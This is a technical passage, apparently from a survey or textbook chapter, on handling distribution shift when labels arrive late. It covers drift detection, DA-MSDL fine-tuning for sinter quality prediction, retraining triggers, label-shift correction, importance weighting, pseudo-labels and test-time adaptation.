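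The monitor can detect virtual drift without labels, but it needs labels from the recent window to detect real drift. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 and 2,000 cases, the monitor detected real drift 2,300 and 3,300 cases after the change, up from 1,300 without the delay. If the same pattern holds at 300 cases a day with a 30-day delay, detection would take about 10,300 cases, or 34 days.

Until labels arrive, a report of virtual drift should be provisional. Oda found that all five known changes in a set of insect recordings affected both the inputs and their relation to the labels. With late labels, the monitor would probably detect the change in the inputs first and report it as virtual, and an operator who trusted that report would leave a failing model in place.

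Label shift is a further complication because it usually changes P(y | x) too, so the monitor can report a real drift. Prati and de Faria distinguish label shift from real drift by tracking recall and specificity (the share of negative cases that the model correctly classifies), which don't depend on how common the classes are. When they cut the share of positives in a simulated stream from 50% to 5%, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.36, while recall and specificity changed by less than 0.01.

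With thresholds set by simulation, the detector raised no more false alarms under label shift than on a stable stream. It detected 86% of sudden 20-point falls in specificity but only 53% of equal falls in recall, because recall can be measured only on positive cases, which are often rare. With thresholds set using shuffled data, it raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on real electricity and airline data in their original order. Correlation between neighbouring cases explains some of these alarms. Gradual changes in the inputs within each class probably explain the rest, and some of those changes may have been harmful.

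## Fine-tuning before prediction when the inputs have shifted

When the inputs shift and the labels are late, an operator can adjust the model at once instead of waiting to learn whether the shift is harmful. This approach, called pre-inference adaptation, changes the model's parameters in response to the current inputs before the model predicts on them. Zhao and colleagues, whose five-point MMD windows were described earlier, built a complete system of this kind, DA-MSDL (drift-aware multi-scale dynamic learning), for a Chinese steel company.

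The company sinters iron ore, which means heating fine ore with fuel until the grains fuse into lumps. One production cycle takes about two hours. A laboratory then measures five properties of the product: total iron, iron(II) oxide, silica, calcium oxide and basicity (here, the ratio of calcium oxide to silica). DA-MSDL predicts all five from sensor readings while the laboratory results are pending.

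The fine-tuning is supervised. The unlabelled inputs determine when to update the network and how large the update should be, but every update trains it on inputs paired with laboratory results. Nearly all of those results come from earlier cycles, so the method depends on the relationship between inputs and results staying roughly the same.

### One production cycle

For each new cycle, DA-MSDL goes through five steps:

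1. Turn the sensor readings into a list of C numbers, and take the five most recent cycles, about ten hours of production, as the current window.
2. Compute the biased estimate of MMD² between this window and the reference window, which holds the five cycles that were current at the last update.
3. Grade the shift by three fixed thresholds.
4. If the score is at least 0.05, fine-tune part or all of the network, and make the current window the new reference.
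5. Predict the five properties.

After an update, the system waits at least three cycles before testing again. It also treats the first three shifts as mild, whatever their scores, so that a temporary early disturbance doesn't trigger a drastic update.

The network has two branches of convolutional layers, one for brief fluctuations and one for slow trends. A later layer merges their outputs, and an output layer turns the result into predictions. The next table shows what each grade changes. The learning-rate factor scales each training step, and the last column is the maximum number of passes through the training examples.

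| MMD² | Grade | Parts updated | Learning-rate factor | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | No shift | None | – | – |
| 0.05 to 0.12 | Mild | Output layer | 0.10 | 30 |
| 0.12 to 0.2 | Moderate | Output layer, merging layer and upper convolutional layers | 0.15 | 40 |
| 0.2 or more | Severe | Whole network | 0.25 | 50 |

Fine-tuning minimises the prediction error plus three penalties. The penalties compare predictions with results over eight consecutive labelled cycles, looking at the change from one cycle to the next, the change in that change, and the variance. Their weights increase with the grade of the shift, from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05 for a mild shift to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 for a severe one. If every prediction is too high by the same amount, all three penalties are zero, and only the prediction error pushes the network to correct the bias.

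### Where the labels come from

During an update, the results of the latest τ cycles are still pending, where τ is the label delay. Each update needs at least 300 examples. The system collects them in this order until it has enough:

1. Cycles in the current window whose results have already returned.
2. Past windows from a replay buffer of up to 800 labelled cycles, provided that their MMD² from the current window is below 0.05.
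3. Copies of those past windows, resampled to a different time scale.
4. Copies of the selected examples with a little random noise added to their features.

The current window supplies very few labeled examples. If results take two cycles, or four hours, three of its five cycles have labels, and the other 297 examples must come from elsewhere. If results take five cycles or more, the window supplies none. The main text gives no value for the delay τ, so a reader can't tell which case applies. The resampled and noisy copies keep the labels of the originals. They may make the network less sensitive to small disturbances, but they contain no new information about how the inputs relate to the results.

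An update therefore mostly retrains the network on past cycles that resemble the present ones. This can help with covariate shift. Suppose the plant uses two ore blends and the network has learned a compromise that fits neither very well. When the second blend returns, training on earlier cycles with that blend should improve the predictions, and the plant doesn't have to wait for new results.

Fine-tuning can't help in the same way with concept drift, because the model would learn the old relation between inputs and labels from the old results. The training wouldn't reveal the problem either. DA-MSDL holds out 10% to 15% of the examples and stops training when the error on them no longer improves, but the held-out examples have old labels too.

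When a blend is entirely new, the buffer holds no similar windows. If the current window has no labels either, the system has nothing to copy, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain how it would reach 300 examples.

*FARM* (2026), a system that sorts malware into families, doesn't retrain after covariate shift because its detector usually flags too few samples for a reliable update. For a new family, it adjusts quickly using a few examples, then retrains once it has at least 100. The retrained model had an average F1 score of 0.94 on such families, compared with 0.85 after the quick adjustment.

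Another option is to pay for labels on the inputs that the detector flags as changed. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) describes a model that recognises internet-connected devices from their network traffic. Its developers had only the flagged inputs labelled, 2.66% of the total, and retrained the model on them. Performance improved substantially but stayed below that of their upper-bound strategy. Similarly, a steel plant could ask its laboratory to rush a few samples after an alarm, so that the update includes some labels from the new conditions.

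### A separate correction when results return

DA-MSDL has a second trigger for errors that build up without a visible shift in the inputs. When the results for a window return, the system computes the mean absolute error e_t across its cycles and the five properties, then smooths it:

ê_t = 0.4 ê_{t−1} + 0.6 e_t

If MMD² is below 0.05 and the smoothed error ê_t exceeds 0.10 for two steps in a row, the system updates the output layer. For example, if the error has been steady at 0.05 and jumps to 0.20, ê_t is 0.14 at the first step and 0.176 at the second, which triggers the update.

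This branch can respond to concept drift because it uses real errors, but it must wait for them. The rule also skips the calculation when too few cycles in the current window have labels. Read literally, the rule would never run the correction with a delay of five cycles or more. If the system instead waits for each window's results, the error it measures is at least τ cycles old.

The threshold of 0.10 is also surprisingly low. In the main experiment, DA-MSDL's average error across the five properties is 0.126. If the threshold uses the same units, as the formula implies, the system's normal error is enough to trigger the correction.

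### What five-cycle windows do to the thresholds

The thresholds for MMD² have a similar problem. As shown earlier, the biased estimate is above zero on average even when nothing has changed. With five independent cycles in each window, its average is

(2/5)(1 − κ)

where κ is the mean kernel value between two independent draws. Noise alone therefore averages above 0.05 whenever κ is below 0.875. It averages above the moderate threshold when κ is below 0.7 and above the severe one when κ is below 0.5.

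Zhao and colleagues set the bandwidth to σ = √(C/2), which makes the kernel exp(−‖a − b‖²/C). If C is large and the C features vary independently, each with standard deviation s, κ is about exp(−2s²). The next table shows the resulting scores.

| Standard deviation s | κ | Average MMD² with no shift | Grade of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.008 | No shift |
| 0.3 | 0.835 | 0.066 | Mild |
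| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.157 | Moderate |
| 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.346 | Severe |

The plant's raw readings lie between 0 and 1, but the system computes MMD on learned features derived from them. The main text doesn't report how much those features vary, so the false alarm rate is unknown. If they vary little, the system would avoid false alarms but miss smaller shifts. With a standard deviation of s = 0.1, for example, every feature would have to move by about 1.5 standard deviations before the average score reached 0.05.

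Three cycles after an update, the current window still shares two cycles with the reference, which lowers the average score to 0.24(1 − κ). This exceeds 0.05 when κ is below about 0.79. However, cycles two hours apart are usually more alike than cycles a day apart, which raises the score. If the mean kernel value is 0.95 within a window and 0.90 between windows, the expected score is 0.4 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12, a moderate shift, although the plant may only be going through its usual slow variation.

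The same bias affects the replay buffer. If κ is below 0.875, a past window from identical conditions will typically score above 0.05, so the system will reject it as too different. DA-MSDL could then raise an alarm when nothing had changed and discard many of the past cycles best suited to the update.

In the extreme case, the alarm goes off at every opportunity, and the system fine-tunes every three cycles. Zhao and colleagues found that small detection windows may trigger updates too often, as expected from the bias. Subtracting the bias, or setting the thresholds from past windows of stable production, would be an easy improvement.

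### Results at the steel plant

The data cover 2,283 cycles from about seven months of production. Zhao and colleagues trained the network on the first 1,500 and ran the system on the remaining cycles, which span about 65 days, with 30 random seeds. The next table gives the average results for each property. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error (MSE) divided by the variance of the true values, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast that always equals the mean of the test period scores 0.

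| Property | MSE | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total iron | 0.0608 | 0.180 | −0.26 |
| Iron(II) oxide | 0.1180 | 0.247 | 0.08 |
| Silica | 0.0066 | 0.057 | 0.66 |
| Calcium oxide | 0.0360 | 0.130 | 0.47 |
| Basicity | 0.0005 | 0.017 | 0.21 |

The mean R² is 0.23. DA-MSDL predicts silica and calcium oxide fairly well, but for total iron it does worse than predicting the mean. Its root mean squared error for total iron is 0.25, while the standard deviation of total iron is about 0.22. The percentage error for total iron is only 0.32%, but this is misleading because total iron hardly varies from its average of roughly 56.

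The errors above average 0.044 (MSE) and 0.126 (mean absolute error), but the "Overall Mean" row of the published table lists 0.768 and 0.613. Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026) tested the network without online updates on the same 2,283 cycles in *Auto-Configured Networks for Multi-Scale Multi-Output Time-Series Forecasting*, and they explain in their table notes that the overall rows contain normalised errors. The normalised MSE (NMSE) divides each property's MSE by that property's variance before averaging. It should equal 1 minus the mean R², and the mean R² of 0.23 gives 0.77, which matches the published 0.768 to two decimal places.

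The next table compares NMSE across models. Ventingformer combines convolutions with attention, OB-ISSID is an online method for identifying industrial processes, and GRU-PLS combines a recurrent network with a linear regression. In the shuffled column, the cycles are in random order, which largely removes the shift between training and test data.

| Model | Sintering, shuffled | Sintering, in order | Water treatment |
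|---|---|---|---|
| DA-MSDL | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 2.54 | 4.34 |
| Ventingformer | 0.28 | 4.58 | 1.76 |
| GRU-PLS | 0.46 | 10.7 | 1.30 |
| LSTM | 0.38 | 114.8 | 0.95 |
| OB-ISSID | 0.30 | 119.7 | 1.35 |

DA-MSDL was the best in every column, but the middle column is a weak test. Most of the other models receive no online updates, and all of them do worse than a constant forecast at the mean, which would score 1. The LSTM's score comes almost entirely from basicity, where its MSE is hundreds of times the variance. Zhao and colleagues don't report a comparison with the last laboratory result or an average of recent ones, which would be more natural baselines for a plant.

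It is also unclear whether all the models were tested on the same data. The overall NMSE figures for OB-ISSID, LSTM and GRU-PLS are identical in the two papers, although the paper on the network alone describes a different split, with 70% of the cycles for training and the last 15% for testing. The Transformer's figure changed from 7.58 to 2.54.

The water-treatment data are public records from an urban plant. Zhao and colleagues kept all the settings from the steel plant, including the MMD thresholds. DA-MSDL's NMSE was 19% lower than that of the LSTM, the best of the other models. This is some evidence that the approach works elsewhere, though it isn't clear that the labels were late in this test.

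The 30 seeds measure how much the result depends on random choices in training. They all use the same order of cycles, so they can't show how the system would do in another season or at another plant.

### Whether the alarm improves the timing

Updating the network seems to help. Without updates, its NMSE was 4.45 on the last 15% of the cycles, compared with 0.77 for DA-MSDL on the last third. When Zhao and colleagues ran the two side by side, they were about equally accurate at first, but the fixed network's error rose as the shift built up.

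But DA-MSDL has advantages over the fixed network besides its alarm. It keeps learning from returned results, and it has a memory that mixes the features of the current cycle with an average from the last four. Removing this memory made the predictions considerably worse, as did removing the encoding of the date and time.

Zhao and colleagues also tested each trigger alone. The system was nearly as accurate with only the MMD trigger as with both, but its error was clearly higher with only the late-label trigger. This shows that the updates after an MMD alarm are useful. However, they are also larger, since the late-label trigger changes only the output layer, so the benefit could come from more training, regardless of when it happens.

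Their measurements of recovery time don't settle this either. After most alarms, the error fell below a set limit within a few cycles, but a brief disturbance would pass that quickly even if nobody updated the network.

*AdaptLSTM* (2026) includes the missing comparison with a fixed update schedule, for forecasts of cloud-computing workloads. All versions use the same network and update rule and differ only in what triggers an update. The next table gives the results for a sudden shift in a stream of 301 steps.

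| Trigger | Updates | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 300 | 0.164 |
| Drift detector | 42 | 0.167 |
| Every 5 steps | 60 | 0.167 |
| Every 8 steps | 37 | 0.168 |

Updating at every step was the most accurate. The detector saved some computation by updating less often, but the timing of the updates hardly affected accuracy. The detector's error was only 0.6% lower than that of the eight-step schedule, which used five fewer updates. The detector also relies on prediction errors, so it would stall if labels were late.

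Retraining on a schedule can even work better than retraining when a detector triggers it. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining policies in 3,933 runs with immediate labels and a limited number of retrainings. On artificial data with an abrupt change, a model retrained on a schedule was 70.3% accurate after the change, compared with 61.8% for retraining when the error passed a threshold and 61.4% for retraining on an ADWIN alarm. With gradual change, the figures were 71.2%, 61.4% and 55.2%. The triggered policies did slightly better only when old conditions kept returning, and that difference was not statistically significant.

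The threshold policy did badly because it used most of its limited retrainings on noise before the change. DA-MSDL has no limit on updates, so a false alarm does less harm. But when the model learned from every new label, none of the policies in Dasari's study differed from never retraining by a practically significant margin. If results at the steel plant come back within a few hours, learning from each one might work as well as the MMD procedure.

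Detectors that use only the inputs have had mixed results as triggers for retraining. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) tried several based on Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. On data from Alibaba, one never raised an alarm, so the model was no better than one without retraining. On data from Google, two raised alarms constantly and used more energy than periodic retraining. On each of the three datasets, at least one detector saved training energy without making the model worse, but an operator would have to know in advance which one to choose.

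*Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) clusters successive batches of files and retrains when the quality of the clusters changes. This was about as accurate as periodic retraining, and both usually did much better than a fixed model. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) forecasts the capacity that computer systems will need. Retraining in response to alarms halved the number of retrainings and improved the forecasts for half of the series, but for one machine periodic retraining was usually much more accurate.

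An alarm that uses no labels can therefore reduce the amount of retraining, but there is only weak evidence that it makes predictions more accurate than retraining on a schedule does. A fair test of DA-MSDL would change only the timing of the updates, keeping their number and size, the network and the labels the same, and would repeat the comparison with several label delays. The alarm is most likely to help when the delay is long and old conditions return, because the buffer then holds relevant labels that are missing from the newest results.

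### Whether a larger shift needs a larger update

DA-MSDL's grades are based on the assumption that a larger distance between windows calls for a larger change to the network. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether distance predicts harm for two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. They applied three distance measures to nine shifts in road traffic, such as from weekdays to weekends, and none reliably ranked the shifts by how much harm they did.

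In San Diego, for example, the change from peak to off-peak hours was the largest of the three shifts, and the errors of Chronos-2 and TimesFM both fell by about a third. The change from weekdays to weekends was the smallest, but it raised Chronos-2's error by 29% and TimesFM's by 8%.

This is partly because both models rescale each series by its recent mean and standard deviation before they forecast. If all the traffic counts rise by b, the forecasts also rise by b and the error doesn't change, but a distance between the raw counts still reflects the whole change. DA-MSDL scales its inputs by fixed values from the training data, so a change in level does reach its network, and distance may be a better guide for that model. Bishi and colleagues didn't test MMD, but Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the shifts they grade as severe were more harmful before the update.

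Weekend error also depends heavily on which days are in the training data. When Bishi and colleagues trained another network, Graph WaveNet, on weekdays only, its average weekend error was 29.3 vehicles per 15 minutes. Training on the same amount of data from a random mix of days lowered the error to 15.4. More fine-tuning on a replay buffer that lacks weekends is unlikely to solve the problem. A buffer should therefore keep examples of every condition the operator expects to return, even if that leaves less room for recent examples.

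Which layers need updating may depend more on the kind of shift than on its size. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one part of an image network at a time on a small set of labelled examples from the new conditions. Updating the first layers worked best for blurred or noisy images, and updating the last layer worked best when the relation between features and labels changed. In both cases, updating only those layers worked better than updating the whole network.

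The next table shows their results for two natural shifts, tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different regions and years.

| Layers updated | Accuracy on tissue slides | Accuracy on satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |

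On the tissue slides, fine-tuning the first layer worked best, probably because the hospitals' images differ in lighting and colour. DA-MSDL instead starts with the output layer and changes the earliest layers only when the shift is severe, even though its alarm detects a change in the inputs. Updating the first layers might correct a slight shift in a sensor's readings more directly. But Zhao and colleagues didn't compare different orders of updating the layers, and results for images may not carry over to sensor data.

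The reason to start small is that a large update on little data can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned about earlier conditions. Suppose a model's predictions are right under the old conditions but 0.5 too low under the new ones, and an update can only add a constant. Training on new examples alone adds 0.5, which corrects the new predictions but makes the old ones 0.5 too high. If the training data also replays an equal number of old examples, the least-squares solution adds 0.25, and both sets of predictions are wrong by 0.25. Replay therefore limits the forgetting, but the model has to adjust more than a constant to fit both conditions.

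Lee and colleagues show that a network can forget severely when it updates itself continually without labels. In one test on corrupted images, updating all the layers reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

Updating the earlier layers can be a better compromise between learning and forgetting than updating only the last ones. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) trained a model with 28 language layers on five tasks in turn. Training only the last five layers caused little forgetting, but the model learned little. Training only the first 23 taught it about as much as training all 28, with much less forgetting.

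A replay buffer protects old knowledge only if its labels are correct. Laboratory results are probably reliable, but early labels in other fields often change. In *SEED* (2026), a malware detector, wrong labels in the buffer significantly reduced performance because the model trained on them repeatedly. *SEED* tested delays of one, three and eleven months before adding new samples, to give their labels time to settle. A longer delay makes the labels more accurate but keeps recent samples out of the buffer when the model may need them most.

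## Learning from unlabelled inputs while labels are pending

DA-MSDL uses the newest inputs to decide when to fine-tune and which old examples to replay, but nearly all the labels it learns from are old. Other methods try to learn from the new inputs themselves. This works best when only the class frequencies have changed, because the operator can then calculate the new frequencies and correct the predictions without new labels. For other shifts, many methods train the model on its own predictions or on a task that needs no labels, and they often do worse than waiting for the labels.

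### Correcting for new class frequencies

Suppose that old labelled cases show a model flags 90% of positives and wrongly flags 20% of negatives. It now flags 41% of live cases. Under label shift each class still produces the same kinds of input, so the 90% and the 20% still hold. If π is the new share of positives, then

0.41 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

and π = (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 30%.

With more than two classes, the operator solves the equation given earlier, in which the predicted class frequencies equal the matrix C times the true class frequencies. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that the solution approaches the true frequencies as the samples grow. They assume label shift, an invertible C, and training data that contain every class now in use.

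The method works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but it requires far more inputs when the model separates positives from negatives poorly. With 300 new inputs, the estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the model flagged 60% of positives and 50% of negatives, the standard error would be about 29 points, because the calculation divides the noise by the difference between those two rates.

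The operator can then reweight each prediction by Bayes' theorem:

P_new(y | x) = w(y) P_old(y | x) / Σ_c w(c) P_old(c | x), with w(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y)

If positives made up 10% of the old cases, their weight is 0.3/0.1 = 3, and the weight of negatives is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. A case that the model gave a 40% chance of being positive now gets (0.4 × 3)/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.78), or 72%. To flag every case with a corrected probability above 50%, the model should therefore flag every case with an old probability above about 21%. The operator still has to estimate π from the flags at the original threshold, because the rates of 90% and 20% apply only at that threshold.

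For two classes, the formula adds the same constant to the log odds of every case. An error in the original log odds therefore stays the same size, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, although the error in the probability can grow or shrink.

The new frequencies also improve the estimate of accuracy. In the flu example, the model flags 27.5% of patients, which implies that 30% have flu. It misses 20% of flu cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients, so its error rate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%, or 9.5%. This is the true error rate, whereas the old calibrated probabilities gave 11.6%. Reweighting doesn't make this model more accurate, however. The chance of flu becomes 87% with a fever and 8% without one, but neither probability crosses 50%, so the predictions stay the same.

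Another way to estimate the frequencies uses the model's probabilities instead of its error rates. Saerens and colleagues proposed it in 2002 as an application of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the old class frequencies.
2. Reweight every prediction to the current estimate of the frequencies.
3. Average the reweighted probabilities over all the new inputs, and take the result as the next estimate.
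4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

In the flu example, the estimates are 19%, 25%, 28% and 29%, and they settle at 30%.

EM needs well-calibrated probabilities for every class. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) show how much this matters in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. A few classes dominated their test sets, which they drew from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The next table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights w, in thousandths, with 2,500 labelled examples for calibration. Vector scaling calibrates a model by rescaling and shifting each class's score. LEIP, their method, starts from the most confident predictions and updates the class frequencies one input at a time.

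| Method | Without calibration | With vector scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted classes | 50.1 | not tested |
| Error rates (RLLS, a stabilised version) | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| EM | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 0.8 |

The error-rate method is therefore the safer choice for an uncalibrated model, and EM or LEIP for a calibrated one.

Class frequencies on a live stream may keep changing, so the operator has to choose a window length, as with a shift detector. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) and *Online Label Shift* (2023) study this problem in terms of dynamic regret, the extra loss compared with using the best model for each moment. No method can keep this regret small if the frequencies change arbitrarily, so the guarantees depend on the total change in frequencies. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) uses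 a version of EM that updates as inputs arrive. Its Dirichlet prior works like a few imaginary examples of each class, which steady the estimate when real examples are scarce.

### When better frequencies don't give better predictions

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether reweighting improved the classifier. Under the most extreme shifts, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall across the classes fell substantially. Under milder shifts, accuracy did not change significantly.

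The fall in recall follows from the formula. Suppose positives drop from 10% to 2% of cases. A case with an old probability of 70% now has one of 30%, so a model with a 50% threshold no longer flags it. This reduces the total number of mistakes but misses more of the rare positives. A bank that loses more from a missed fraud than from a false alarm should use the new probabilities but set its threshold based on those losses.

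Correcting for a shift that hasn't happened also does harm. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested a correction that removes the influence of the training frequencies. The correction helped when an unbalanced stream became balanced, but it lowered accuracy when the stream stayed as unbalanced as the training data. An operator should therefore correct the predictions only when the estimated change is clearly larger than its standard error. With 300 inputs and the model above, a rise from 10% to 13% could easily be noise.

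The greater danger is that the shift isn't label shift. Suppose positives stay at 10%, but the negative cases change so that the model wrongly flags 30% of them instead of 20%. The model then flags 0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%, or 36% of cases, and the calculation gives a positive share of 23%. The operator would lower the threshold, causing even more false alarms. Once labels arrive, the operator can check the label shift assumption by looking at recall and specificity, which Prati and de Faria use to tell label shift from concept drift.

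The method can also miss a mismatch in the set of classes. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), the target hospitals' labelling standard had no way to record one of the tumour classes. None of the frequency estimates or detection procedures tested revealed this gap, which could be identified only from the patient groups' documentation.

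### Weighting old examples under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the relation of label to input stays the same, so old labelled examples remain correct but appear in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions during training. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of an input, then for any loss ℓ,

average of ℓ over new cases = average of [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ over old cases

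Suppose applicants in their twenties rise from 10% to 50% of a lender's customers. Each old example from that group gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and every other example gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Retraining with these weights minimises the model's expected loss on the new mix.

Weighting the old examples also adds noise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much information remains. For 1,000 old examples with these weights, it is 360. If people in their twenties made up only 1% of the old customers, it would be about 40, because ten examples would carry half the total weight. If the old customers included nobody in their twenties, no weighting could make up for their absence. Lipton and colleagues note that adaptation is impossible in general when the new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones.

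In practice the operator has to estimate q(x)/p(x). Kernel mean matching weights the old inputs so that their mean embedding is as close as possible to that of the new inputs, which minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the two. The operator can also train a domain classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, since its odds that an input is new are proportional to the ratio. Both methods become unreliable when inputs have many features, because nearly every new input can then look unlike the old ones.

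Importance weighting also works less well for deep networks. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which its effect faded as training went on. This is likely because a large network can eventually fit every training example, whatever the weights. The weights matter more for a small model that can fit some groups better only by fitting others worse.

The choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift can matter more than the quality of the estimate. In the flu example, the share of patients with a fever rises from 12.5% to 27.5%. If the operator assumes covariate shift, 64% of patients with a fever still have flu, and the estimated flu share is 19%. If the operator assumes label shift, the estimate is 30%. The inputs are the same under both assumptions, so the operator has to choose using knowledge of the process that produces the data. Lipton and colleagues consider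 label shift plausible when the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift plausible when the inputs cause the label.

### Pseudo-labels and self-supervised training

When neither assumption seems safe, an operator can treat the model's own predictions as labels and train on them. These pseudo-labels are available immediately and need no annotation, but they contain no independent evidence about whether the model is right.

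A fraud model may give a new payment a 90% chance of being fraudulent. For a model with a logistic output, the training gradient on the raw score is p − t, where p is the prediction and t is the label. A hard pseudo-label sets t = 1 here, so the gradient is −0.1 and training pushes the prediction towards 100%. If the payment is honest, the model becomes more certain of its mistake. It may then assign the same wrong label to similar payments and train on those too. Researchers call this reinforcement of a model's own errors confirmation bias.

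Using the model's own predicted probabilities as soft labels gives a gradient of zero, so the model learns nothing. A pseudo-label therefore has to draw on something besides the current prediction. *DT-GOL* combines that prediction with the soft labels of neighbouring points and an average of earlier predictions for the same class that true labels have confirmed. It gives less weight to less certain sources.

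This helps if nearby inputs tend to share a label. If the relation between inputs and labels has reversed, as it did for input 1 in the earlier two-value example, the neighbours carry the same outdated information as the model.

Some methods rely on pseudo-labels permanently because no true labels arrive after the start. They track each class as a cluster of points that moves through the input space. Umer and Polikar (2020) review several of them in *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms*. SCARGC clusters each new batch and gives every cluster the label of the nearest earlier one, while COMPOSE labels the new points and carries those at the core of each class forward as training data. APT models each class as a mixture of groups that drift steadily. All of them need the clusters to move slowly enough to remain identifiable, and Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues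 (2024) conclude in *AiGAS-dEVL* that tracking without labels is feasible only for gradual drift. Performance also depends heavily on the stream. In Fahy and Yang's results, four trackers all had an F1 score of 0.99 on one artificial stream of four rotating classes, but between 0.19 and 0.33 on two other four-class streams.

Self-supervised training avoids guessing labels by giving the network a task defined by the inputs alone, such as producing similar features for two altered copies of one photograph. The network can learn features suited to the new inputs this way, but it still needs labelled examples to connect those features to classes. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) reports that a method based on self-supervised training corrected many of the model's initial mistakes, which suggests less confirmation bias.

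### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on unlabelled inputs while it is in use. The best-known method is Tent, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021. It relies on batch-normalisation layers, which many image networks contain. Such a layer rescales each internal feature z:

z′ = γ(z − m)/s + β

Here m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are learned parameters. For each batch of new inputs, Tent does the following:

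1. Replace m and s in every such layer with the values from the current batch.
2. Compute the class probabilities p_c for each input.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, −Σ_c p_c ln p_c, and average it over the batch.
4. Change γ and β by one gradient step that lowers this average, and leave all other parameters alone.
5. Carry the new γ and β over to the next batch.

Step 1 is useful by itself. If every image gets darker, the features may all move in the same direction, and subtracting the new mean removes much of the change. Step 3 uses entropy to measure the model's uncertainty. With two classes, entropy is 0.67 when the model is 60% confident in its prediction, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%, so lowering it makes the model more confident.

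Greater confidence can also make the model more accurate, because all inputs share γ and β. If most of the fairly confident predictions are right, adjusting γ and β to strengthen them may also move uncertain inputs towards the right class.

The entropy of a model's predictions doesn't depend on which ones are right. With two classes, a raw score z and a predicted probability p, the gradient of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p), so each step of minimizing entropy pushes the score further from zero. The push is strongest at about 82% confidence, so a wrong prediction at 80% gets a stronger push than a correct one at 60%. A model that assigns every input to one class with complete certainty has an average entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

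Batches with an unusual mix of classes also cause problems. If a batch contains mostly one class, m and s describe that class, and normalising with them can remove the feature that identifies it. Live streams often produce such batches. Tent also doesn't apply to many of the models used for tabular data, such as decision trees, because they have no normalisation layers.

Later methods try to stop errors from accumulating. EATA skips inputs with very uncertain predictions and penalises changes to important parameters. CoTTA trains the model to match a slowly changing copy of itself, called a teacher, and randomly restores some parameters to their original values. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) instead keeps the teacher fixed, so that the student's errors can't affect it. Weakening the starting model by adding noise to its parameters made most of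 the original methods adapt worse. The fixed-teacher versions were no more sensitive to the starting model than the originals, and sometimes less. Test-time adaptation therefore helps least when a model has already become unreliable, which may be when an operator most needs it.

### Four image streams with late labels

Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, compared these approaches in a setting where true labels keep arriving, but late. At each step the model predicts on a new batch of images, receives the labels of the batch from d steps earlier, and then trains before the next batch. They tested delays of 10, 50 and 100 steps on four streams in order of time:

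- CLOC contains 39 million photographs from 2007 to 2014, and the model predicts which of 712 regions each comes from.
- CGLM contains 430,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks.
- FMoW contains satellite images from 2002 to 2017, and the model predicts the type of land use.
- Yearbook contains 33,431 portraits from American high schools between 1930 and 2013, and the model predicts the student's gender.

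The baseline trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the latest labelled batch and a random batch from a memory of about 524,000 labelled examples. It did not use the unlabelled images.

Accuracy on CLOC fell from 20.2% without a delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. Cutting the delay to 50 steps recovered only 1.1 points, while cutting it to 10 recovered about 4, so about half of the loss came from the first 10 steps. The pattern was even stronger on CGLM, where the first 10 steps of delay lowered accuracy by 7.9 points and the next 90 by only 1.5 more. On such streams, getting labels somewhat sooner helps little unless they arrive almost immediately.

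These steps were short, with 100 steps on CLOC covering 12,800 photographs, or roughly a day's worth on average. Images from one place also tend to arrive in bursts, so a model with immediate labels can do well by repeating recent answers without learning much from the images. Part of the drop in performance on CLOC may therefore come from losing this shortcut, and that part is a poor guide to streams where labels don't repeat this way.

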